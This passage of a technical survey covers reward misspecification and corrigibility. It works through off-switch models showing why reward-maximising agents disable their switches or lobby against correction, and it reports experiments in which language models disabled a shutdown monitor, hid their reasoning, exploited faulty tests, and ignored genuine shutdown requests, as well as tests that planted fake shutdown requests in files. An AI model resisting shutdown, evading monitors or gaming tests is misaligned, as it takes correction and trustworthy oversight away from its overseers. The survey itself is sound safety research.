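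Power in these theorems is also a much weaker notion than power over people. An agent that keeps its options open so that it can help others has power in this sense too. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly selected desires only bias agents towards certain choices, without guaranteeing them. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that disempowering people may even reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

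In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis that they will. He drops the MDP's discounted rewards and studies agents that maximise the expected value of any utility function over final outcomes. He finds that power, by several measures, is useful for most randomly generated goals. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, if one option leaves only outcomes A and B attainable and another leaves only C and D, neither set of outcomes contains the other. The ranking becomes more informative when an agent can gain almost absolute power, because an option that leaves every outcome attainable is at least as good as any other for every goal.

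When a model gives the agent one way to be off and many rewarding ways to stay on, designers can't expect a reward function they chose for other reasons to favour being off.

### Penalising side effects

If designers can't list every harm, they can try to penalise large changes in general. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, charges the agent for states that it can no longer reach. It compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

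d(s, b) = (1 / |S|) Σₓ max(0, Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x))

In the simplest version, Reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. In a discounted version, Reach(s, x) is smaller the longer it takes to get from s to x. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can stand on either side of a room that contains a vase. The four states are its two positions with the vase intact and the same two with it broken. The robot can reach all four states while the vase is intact but only two once it is broken, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If running through the vase gives 1 more reward than going around it, and the penalty βd is subtracted once, any β above 2 makes the robot go around, even though the reward function doesn't mention the vase.

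The penalty misses harm that can be undone. A robot that parks across a wheelchair ramp all day can still reach every state it could reach before, so in the simplest version d = 0. The formula also weights all states equally. Spilling a bag of sand can make thousands of exact arrangements of sand and bag unreachable, and so incur a larger penalty than breaking a valuable vase.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designers pick n auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest value the agent can get under the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Apart from a choice of scale, the agent maximises

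R(s, a) − (λ / n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the absolute value of changes in what the agent can achieve, so it penalises gains as much as losses. It therefore penalises an action that greatly increases what the agent can achieve under many rewards, which is close to what the power-seeking theorems call a gain in power.

One test of attainable utility preservation (AUP) used a grid world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. An ordinary agent took the shortest path, which pushes the box into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. The AUP agent took a longer path and moved the box in a way it could reverse, although its auxiliary rewards didn't single out the box.

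AUP fails if the harm doesn't change the auxiliary Q-values. If the auxiliary rewards all depend only on the robot's position, for example, breaking the vase changes no Qᵢ, so the penalty is 0 and the robot runs through the vase as before. Random rewards over whole states avoid this in a small grid, but in a large world someone has to choose which features the rewards depend on, and they may leave out the same features that the original reward function left out. The ramp and vase examples also show that neither penalty bounds the loss of true reward, since both can be 0 however large the harm is.

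### Choosing among the best plans of a trusted policy

Designers can bound unknown harm if they have a policy they already trust, such as the ordinary behaviour of a competent person. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this idea in a 2016 workshop paper on "quantilizers". Her example of the problem is an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

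A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible plans by proxy reward. It keeps the highest-ranked plans, up to a total probability of q, and draws one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1 per cent of what the trusted policy would do.

Let b(a) be the probability that the trusted policy gives to plan a, and let h(a) be the expected harm of that plan, which may be unknown but is never negative. The quantilizer gives each plan it keeps the probability b(a)/q and all others 0. (If a plan falls on the boundary, it keeps only part of that plan's probability.) Its expected harm is therefore

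Σ over kept plans (b(a) / q) h(a) ≤ (1 / q) Σ over all plans b(a) h(a)

The quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the trusted policy. If the trusted policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in ten thousand. It reaches this bound when all the disastrous plans are among the best 1 per cent by proxy reward, which one should expect if the proxy rewards whatever leads to the disaster.

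The designers don't have to define h, but they need evidence that the trusted policy is safe. Showing that its risk of disaster is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a disaster. The example still allows one expected disaster over 10,000 runs of the quantilizer.

Applying the rule at every step is much worse. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each with probability 0.01, whatever it did before. The trusted policy then causes the disaster with probability one in a million. If those actions have the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 at every step takes all three with certainty. In general, each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of events by up to 1/q, so T steps can multiply it by up to (1/q)ᵀ. Even q = 0.5 allows a factor of about a million after 20 steps.

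Choosing a whole plan at the start keeps the factor at 1/q but limits how much the agent can improve. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and the trusted policy gets each one right with probability 0.1. It gets 10 right on average, and the best 1 per cent of its complete plans get about 19 right. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step can get all 100 right, but its safety factor rises to 10¹⁰⁰. The guarantee is most useful for tasks that the trusted policy already does well fairly often.

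### Staying close in what the agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues ask when a limited departure from a trusted policy is guaranteed to increase true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated (r > 0) over the state-action pairs that the trusted policy visits. In the traffic simulator, for example, speed and short commutes are correlated as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. They call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This definition rules out fewer proxies than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a conflict between the two rewards counts only if it leaves the designers worse off than they were with the trusted policy.

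Their measure of distance compares occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. If μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ the trusted one's, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ μ₀(s, a) × (μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1)²

It is 0 if the two policies visit everything equally often, and very large if the new policy often visits pairs that the trusted policy rarely does. With both gains in standard deviations of the respective reward under the trusted policy, the theorem states

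true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

The proof writes the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). Changing the policy reweights the state-action pairs, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

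A quantilizer that makes a single choice has χ² = 1/q − 1, so the theorem also applies to it. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy reward that is normally distributed under the trusted policy.

| Fraction kept, q | χ² | Proxy gain | True gain is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

Stricter selection improves the guarantee at first but eventually removes it. The agent may still do well in the case shown in the last row, where the true gain would be 2.4 if the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal. But a correlation of 0.9 also allows rare cases in which the proxy is badly wrong, and strict selection can select mostly those cases.

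Comparing policies by their occupancy measures matters because small differences at each step can accumulate, which is also why quantilizing at every step is dangerous. Designers who train language models from human feedback usually penalise differences between the action probabilities of the trained policy and the trusted one. In a simulation where a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has similar action probabilities to the trusted one, but the differences accumulate until glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the true gain. The two approaches are equivalent when the agent makes only one choice, as in their chatbot experiment, which treats a complete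 answer as a single choice.

Experiments compared the penalty on actions with the penalty on visits in several environments. The penalty on actions uses KL divergence, the usual choice for language models, and the penalty on visits uses χ² divergence over state-action pairs. In the tomato grid world, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs.

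| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the trusted policy in all four environments. With the penalty on visits, it did better than the trusted policy in all four, while the penalty on actions made little difference in two. These results use the best strength for each penalty, and finding it required measuring the true reward, which designers usually can't do so freely. The theorem suggests a strength of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy, but estimating r also requires a sample of true rewards. The algorithm estimates χ² with a neural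 network, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the trained policies.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for policies that visit any state-action pair the trusted policy never visits, since χ² is then infinite. Such policies include completely new strategies, even excellent ones. Because the bound is relative to the trusted policy, an agent can satisfy it while repeating all the harm that policy already does.

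## Accepting shutdown and correction

People can limit the harm from a wrong reward function by switching the agent off or giving it a better reward function, but an agent that maximises reward may have a reason to stop them. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people in charge. To prove results about corrigibility, researchers model the off switch in the MDP as an action or event that leads to an absorbing "off" state.

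### A robot with an off switch

Three states are enough to show the problem. The robot is on in both "stoppable" and "unstoppable", but its switch works only in "stoppable". The third state, "off", is absorbing.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | Work | 1 | Stoppable (0.9) or off (0.1) |
| Stoppable | Disable the switch | 0 | Unstoppable (1) |
| Unstoppable | Work | 1 | Unstoppable (1) |
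| Off | Stay off | 0 | Off (1) |

With γ = 0.9, a robot that always works has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. A robot that first disables the switch has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal robot therefore disables its switch, although the switch is not part of its reward function. Disabling the switch is optimal whenever the chance of a press per step exceeds ((1 − γ)/γ)², which is 1.2 per cent for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 per cent for γ = 0.99.

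It is hard to set the right reward for the robot being off. Suppose being off gives a reward of r per step, and the robot can press its own switch, which takes a step it could have spent working. The robot disables the switch if r is below about 0.79, presses it if r is above about 1.23, and leaves it alone in between. If its work becomes twice as valuable, both limits double, so at r = 1 the robot would disable the switch.

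This range exists only because tampering takes a step of work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects without a press reliably prevents the press. One that prefers the outcome it expects after a press reliably causes it, so an agent leaves the switch alone only if it is indifferent between the two.

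Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed what a better design has to achieve. As Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases them, the conditions are:

- The agent shuts down when people press the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- Any sub-agents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
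- Otherwise it pursues its intended goal as usual.

The last condition rules out a robot that is safe because it does nothing. Even meeting all five conditions may not be enough. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that provably satisfies them and is still less corrigible than one would like.

### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

An agent may accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows the action's value, u. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as high as the expected value of acting, E[u], and that of switching off, 0.

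For example, suppose the robot thinks u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2, and waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits if e is below 0.4. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that u is +10, it waits only if the person errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

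The result therefore depends on both the robot's uncertainty and its goal. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the robot must already be trying to maximise the person's utility, and that nobody knows how to ensure this. A robot that is confidently wrong about what people want will treat their attempts to stop it as mistakes.

The person also needs the right information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) showed that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can reduce the robot's incentive to wait. Nayebi explains that this happens because waiting conveys information. Suppose a robot has to drill into a panel. The robot can see which drill bit it has, and the four combinations below are equally likely.

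| | Wooden panel | Metal panel |
|---|---|---|
| Wood bit | +5 | −1 |
| Metal bit | −6 | +4 |

If the person sees neither the bit nor the panel, the robot can ask permission when it has the wood bit and switch itself off when it has the metal bit. The person always agrees, and the average value is 1, the best possible in this case. If the person can see the panel, the best joint plan is for the robot to drill without asking when it has the wood bit and ask only when it has the metal bit. The person can then infer from a request that the robot has the metal bit, and agrees only if the panel is metal. This plan averages 2, whereas asking every time averages 0.75. The robot bypasses the person in half the cases, although both want the same thing and neither makes mistakes. If the robot could say which bit it has, asking every time would be best, with an average of 2.25.

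### Interruptions during learning

A learning agent may come to avoid the places where people interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked which learning algorithms end up with the policy they would have learned without interruptions. The answer differs between two standard algorithms that learn the value Q(s, a) of each action. After each step, both move their estimate towards a target:

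- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Suppose a robot can take a road worth 7 or go through a yard. In the yard, carrying on earns 10 and turning back earns 0, and a supervisor makes the robot turn back half the time. With γ = 1, Q-learning values the yard at 10, because its update uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa values the yard at 5, the average over the actions the robot carries out, so the robot learns to take the road and avoid the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update using the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

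The agent must still get enough chances to explore, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. *The Veto Variable* describes the guarantee as specific to particular algorithms, with no general implication for deployed agents. Hudson points out a more serious restriction, which is that the model's states can't include the agent itself or the shutdown signal. If the supervisor carries the robot out of the yard instead of changing its action, the interruption becomes an ordinary transition. Q-learning then also values the yard at 5 and, in the three-state example, would learn to disable the switch.

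### Compensating the agent for a correction

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, makes the payment for shutdown adjust itself. People can upload a new reward function through an input terminal, including one that makes the agent switch itself off. When a new function i replaces the old function p in state s, the agent receives its ordinary reward for that step plus a balancing term:

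V_p(s) − V_i(s)

V_p(s) is the reward an optimal agent could get from s if p stayed in force forever, and V_i(s) is the same for i. The term exactly compensates the agent for the change. If a press gives the three-state robot a new reward function, working is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses. Disabling the switch is worth only 9, so the robot does not disable it.

Holtman tested this in a simulated factory that makes ten cars per step. A petrol car is at first worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the factory's sixth action, people change the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay this change by making only nine petrol cars and using the remaining resources to lobby. Each lobbying action reduces its reward by 2 but postpones the change by L steps, and each postponed step is worth 20 instead of 10. Ignoring discounting, lobbying increases total reward when L exceeds 0.2. An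 agent without the balancing term lobbied, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the change altogether. The agent with the term never lobbied, whatever the value of L.

Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change, as long as the terminal correctly records the previous function. This removes the agent's motive to resist a change, but also its motive to prepare for one, so it might dismantle the terminal for spare parts or scrap machinery that only a later reward function would need. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who controls future uploads. This second theorem requires the terminal to be isolated in a way that Holtman finds "surprisingly difficult" to express in plain language. The agent also accepts bad corrections, so if people change their minds and want petrol cars again, it makes them.

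### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi begins with an impossibility result. It covers finite, partially observable MDPs in which:

- shutting down pays 0 forever;
- a rewiring action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
- states that people consider catastrophic pay a positive reward.

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function can't satisfy all five conditions of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. It avoids shutdown if it can earn any reward by staying on, rewires its rewards if it can, and goes through a catastrophe if that is the only way to reach a rich resource.

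Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five utilities, weighted by α₁ to α₅ so that the more important ones dominate. The setting is an off-switch game in which the agent can also send messages. The last column shows one possible choice of weights.

| Utility | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 8 |
| Switch access | Minus the expected change in whether the switch works | 5 |
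| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | Minus a side-effect penalty between 0 and 1, based on attainable utility preservation | 3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | 1 |

The weights have to decrease and satisfy three inequalities. With B = 1 and c_min = −1, they hold for the weights in the table:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅ (8 > 6.5)
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ (4 > 2.5)
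- α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min| (3 > 2)

The proof requires c_min to be the mildest nonzero value of the low-impact utility. Setting it to −1 means that any impact incurs the full penalty.

Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact penalty, and only then pursues the task. The proof corrects one fault at a time. If the assistant sometimes acts without permission, the proof replaces each such action with waiting. At worst, waiting comes with a lie, the full impact penalty and the worst task result, and scores 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. At best, acting without permission scores −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The replacement therefore gains at least 3, so an optimal assistant never acts without permission. Replacing a lie with the truth also gains at least 3, and removing an impact penalty gains at least 1. This last step assumes that some truthful message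 always brings the impact penalty to zero, which is doubtful because most useful work changes something.

These three gains also determine how much error the design tolerates:

Probability of failure ≤ Cε, where C = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/1 = 5/3

The agent fails if it acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty. The error ε is the planner's shortfall from the optimum plus four times the largest error in the learned utility. If the shortfall and the largest error are both 0.01, then ε = 0.05 and the probability of failure is at most 0.083. A bound of one in a million requires ε below 0.0000006. The bound is also sensitive to c_min, the mildest impact penalty. Lowering c_min from 1 to 0.7 raises C from 1.7 to 10.7, and at 2/3 or below the third inequality fails.

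An assistant that accepts shutdown can still do harm if the person approves harmful actions. Nayebi proves that expected task utility is at least zero if shutdown is not harmful on average and the person always stops actions that look worse than shutdown.

### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

The obvious objection is that Nayebi's assistant waits because its largest utility rewards waiting. The design avoids the impossibility result because its game has no rewiring action and directly rewards the wanted behaviour. Using five utilities doesn't avoid the result, since their weighted sum is also a single reward function. Nayebi's published version of 2026 adds a penalty for changing the assistant's utilities, but a penalty only helps if it outweighs what the assistant gains by rewiring.

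The theorem still adds to its assumptions by showing how large the weights must be and how errors affect the result. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is learning the utilities accurately, and calls this an ordinary machine-learning problem. For language models, the proposals include measuring deference by the probability of a stop token and truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy.

The word "ordinary" seems too optimistic. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. Like any proxy reward, a learned utility can be accurate on average but badly wrong in the rare situations that maximising it favours. A model that answers factual questions well may still lie when lying helps it. The guarantee also requires someone to approve every action, which is realistic for a few important decisions but not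 for thousands of small ones.

### More rounds and modified agents

Nayebi extends the theorem to T rounds with discount factor γ, and to sub-agents that inherit the same utilities. In the July 2025 version, each of the three gains must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Otherwise, correcting a fault in one round could lose more utility in later rounds than it gains. With the example weights, M is 21 and the smallest gain is 1, so γ must be below 1/43.

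Changing the weights doesn't help much. The three gains can exceed the required amount only if α₁ is more than twice that amount and α₂, α₃ and α₄ are each above it. M is then more than five times the required amount, which is impossible if γ is 1/11 or more. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, but this comes from adjusting one weight at a time. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards.

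If there are no errors, the probability of failure is zero for any number of rounds. If there are errors, the bound on this probability grows very quickly with the number of rounds, because a discounted total hardly changes when the assistant fails in a late round. For γ = 0.02 and five rounds, the bound is about 51 million times the error.

Nayebi also considers agents that attackers have modified, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs some computer program and misbehaves if the program stops. A perfect verifier could then determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result applies to agents that can run arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. For a finite MDP and a memoryless policy, a model checker can always determine whether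 the agent will violate corrigibility.

Limiting the number of steps also makes the question easier. Nayebi describes a randomised test that runs in polynomial time. A verifier simulates the agent many times for H steps and adds noise to protect private data. But the paper defines "safe" as a violation probability of exactly zero, while the test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. A lower threshold would require more runs, as in testing the ledge.

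### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, turns almost any goal into one that accepts changes. It first gives the agent a free way to refuse them, so that every action comes in two versions, a₀ (refuse updates) and a₁ (accept them). It then replaces the original goal with the reward

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses

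Q(s, a₀) is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking the action and refusing updates. The bonus δ is any positive number. The new discount factor is 0, so the agent maximises only the immediate reward, but Q already contains the long-run consequences. For the three-state robot in "stoppable", the values are:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse | 10 | 10 |
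| Work, accept | 9.1 | 10 + δ |
| Disable, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

Refusing shutdown carries no penalty, so disabling the switch only wastes a step. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing, so the robot works and accepts shutdown. Even a large bonus gives it no reason to cause its own shutdown, because it receives the bonus for accepting whether or not a request arrives.

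Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives official updates would never change which actions are optimal. Theorem 3.1 states that Hudson's transformation makes a goal corrigible, and that the transformed goal earns as much as the original until the first update request. This holds if the original goal does not value its own survival for its own sake and if an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. An extended version covers sub-agents, but to use it, designers need a list of the actions that create incorrigible sub-agents.

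The proof holds only if Q is accurate, including for the case in which the agent refuses. It also doesn't rule out ways of blocking requests that carry no penalty, so designers have to attach a small penalty to each of them. The agent will still dismantle the switch if doing so helps with the task itself, as in Holtman's spare parts example.

In a grid-world experiment, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request with probability 0.9, but it could first push a button that disabled the tile. Hudson trained each design 64 times. The table shows the percentage of agents that showed each behaviour when only the official shutdown channel was active.

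| Design | Accepted shutdown | Refused | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8 | 85.9 | 0 |
| Small reward for shutdown | 7.8 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9.4 | 82.8 | 0 |
| No ability to refuse | 1.6 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Transformed goal | 92.2 | 0 | 0 |

Taking away the ability to refuse led most agents to disable the tile, as the theory predicts. The comparison with the large reward is less informative. An optimal agent would have accepted that reward, which was four times the reward for reaching the target, but few agents did. All agents started from pretraining in which they refused shutdown, and the ordinary designs may not have trained long enough to change this behaviour.

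In a second grid world, picking certain fruit triggered an update to the agent's goal. The transformed agents accepted 97.7 per cent of updates, and agents given a large reward for updates accepted 96.4 per cent. The rewarded agents differed in the fruit they picked, often ignoring other fruit to get an update.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faulty tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to do this in their reasoning. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4 per cent of cases. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to exploit the tests in 92.2 per cent of cases, so accepting shutdown did not make them behave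 well otherwise. The experiment shows that these models follow such a prompt. Training them on the transformed reward would give stronger evidence.

### Comparing only histories of equal length

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, where length is the time before shutdown, so it doesn't regard a longer history as better or worse than a shorter one. In the three-state example, over any given number of steps, a robot that disables its switch earns one unit less than a robot that keeps working. The robot therefore works and leaves the switch alone. *The Veto Variable* points out that, unlike the off-switch game, this proposal doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about the goal.

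Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in grid worlds where pressing a button prolongs the game. They rewarded agents for collecting coins efficiently, however long the game lasted, and for choosing unpredictably between game lengths. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this can lose an unlimited amount of reward. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An agent trained this way picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it does as well as possible within each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

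How much this matters depends on how the agent prolongs its operation. If it does so by blocking a shutdown, losing the coins is a consequence of the behaviour the designers wanted. If it does so by recharging its battery, the designers lose something useful and gain no safety. Hudson raises a separate objection that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain, so a plan that matters only in that unlikely case can influence what the agent does.

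### Whether agents would resist a request

Thorstad also argues that the theorems leave out the request that usually comes before a shutdown. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes will prefer to comply. Thornley's theorem excludes this preference because it assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it might have tampered with its shutdown button, not about whether it did.

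Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023). They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. The swapping argument from the power-seeking theorems then implies that, in unfamiliar states, few of these reward functions favour shutdown if the agent can keep returning to many states. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise, just as someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake merely because it is new.

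These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as predictions about real agents, but they are less helpful to a designer who wants a guarantee, because an agent complies out of respect for people's wishes only if its training has given it that respect. The off-switch game depended on the same assumption. Thorstad's narrower claim is that arguments for existential risk need evidence that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe, and neither theorem provides that evidence.

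In experiments, some language models have resisted shutdown during ordinary tasks. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which three of thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions. The team, which includes Thornley, gave the models a tool to check whether a request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, at 11.7 per cent. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often giving unfinished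 work as the reason. That may not be the real reason, but carrying on after a genuine request violates the first condition of Soares and colleagues.

Without the checking tool, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read. The right response was to keep working, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 stopped in one. The three-state model and the off-switch game leave out this difficulty because nobody in them can forge a press of the switch.

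## Whether a proof survives a change in the environment

A theorem about a shield, a cost budget or an off switch holds in the MDP it was proved for. The agent's actual environment only resembles that MDP and may change after testing ends. The classical shield's guarantee still holds after any change in the transition probabilities, as long as no new transition becomes possible. A guarantee that relies on the probabilities themselves weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the change and how long the agent runs.

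### How errors add up over a run

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's next-state distribution is within ε of the true one. Now imagine running the same policy in the model and in the real environment side by side. While both are in the same state, one can pair their random moves so that they go to different states with probability at most ε. After H steps, they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. An event can happen in one and not in the other only if they have separated, so for any event that H steps decide,

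difference in probability ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simpler bound, Hε, capped at 1. Bian and Abate proved the sharper bound for Markov chains in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) and showed that it can't be improved.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the simpler bound is 1, which is useless to a designer. The sharper bound is 0.63, which is hardly more useful. An error this large is possible. If a robot breaks with probability 0.001 at each step and the model omits this, its risk of breaking within 1,000 steps is 0 in the model and 0.63 in reality.

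A proof that the risk is at most ν in the model therefore shows only that the real risk is at most ν + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. If the bound is to rise by no more than 0.01 over 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about 0.00001. Confirming that ε is this small takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, even for an action that can fail in only one way.

The bound improves if runs end early. If a run in the model lasts N steps on average, the same pairing argument shows that the difference is at most Nε, however long the longest runs are. If runs never end, there is no useful bound, because any overlooked risk per step, however small, eventually breaks the robot.

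### The simulation lemma

Discounting keeps the error finite even for endless runs. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right. The simulation lemma then bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its real value by

γε / (1 − γ)²

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002). The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice because an error can occur at any step within the horizon and then affect the reward at every later step.

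Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace another ε of probability at every step, even when it has already misplaced all of it. By tracking how much probability the two processes still share, they obtain a smaller bound:

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

The table compares the two for γ = 0.99, where no policy can have a value above 100.

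| Error per step, ε | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

They also show that no smaller bound is possible. In one MDP, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it moves with probability ε at each step into a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. The difference in value equals the bound, so a model error can reduce value as much as a lower discount factor would. An agent that finds the best policy for the model and then follows it in the real environment loses at most twice the bound.

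The lemma applies to discounted costs as well as rewards, so it can show that a policy stays near its cost budget after the environment changes. Like any discounted budget, it can't rule out a late disaster, because discounting gives later costs less weight.

### How accurate a world model would have to be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), ask what it would take to trust an agent with decisions such as setting tax rates. In their MDP, the reward for an action is a kind of average of people's satisfaction with the state that follows. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected discounted total falls short of the best possible by at most η. They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if the agent has a world model with

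D < η²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8U²)

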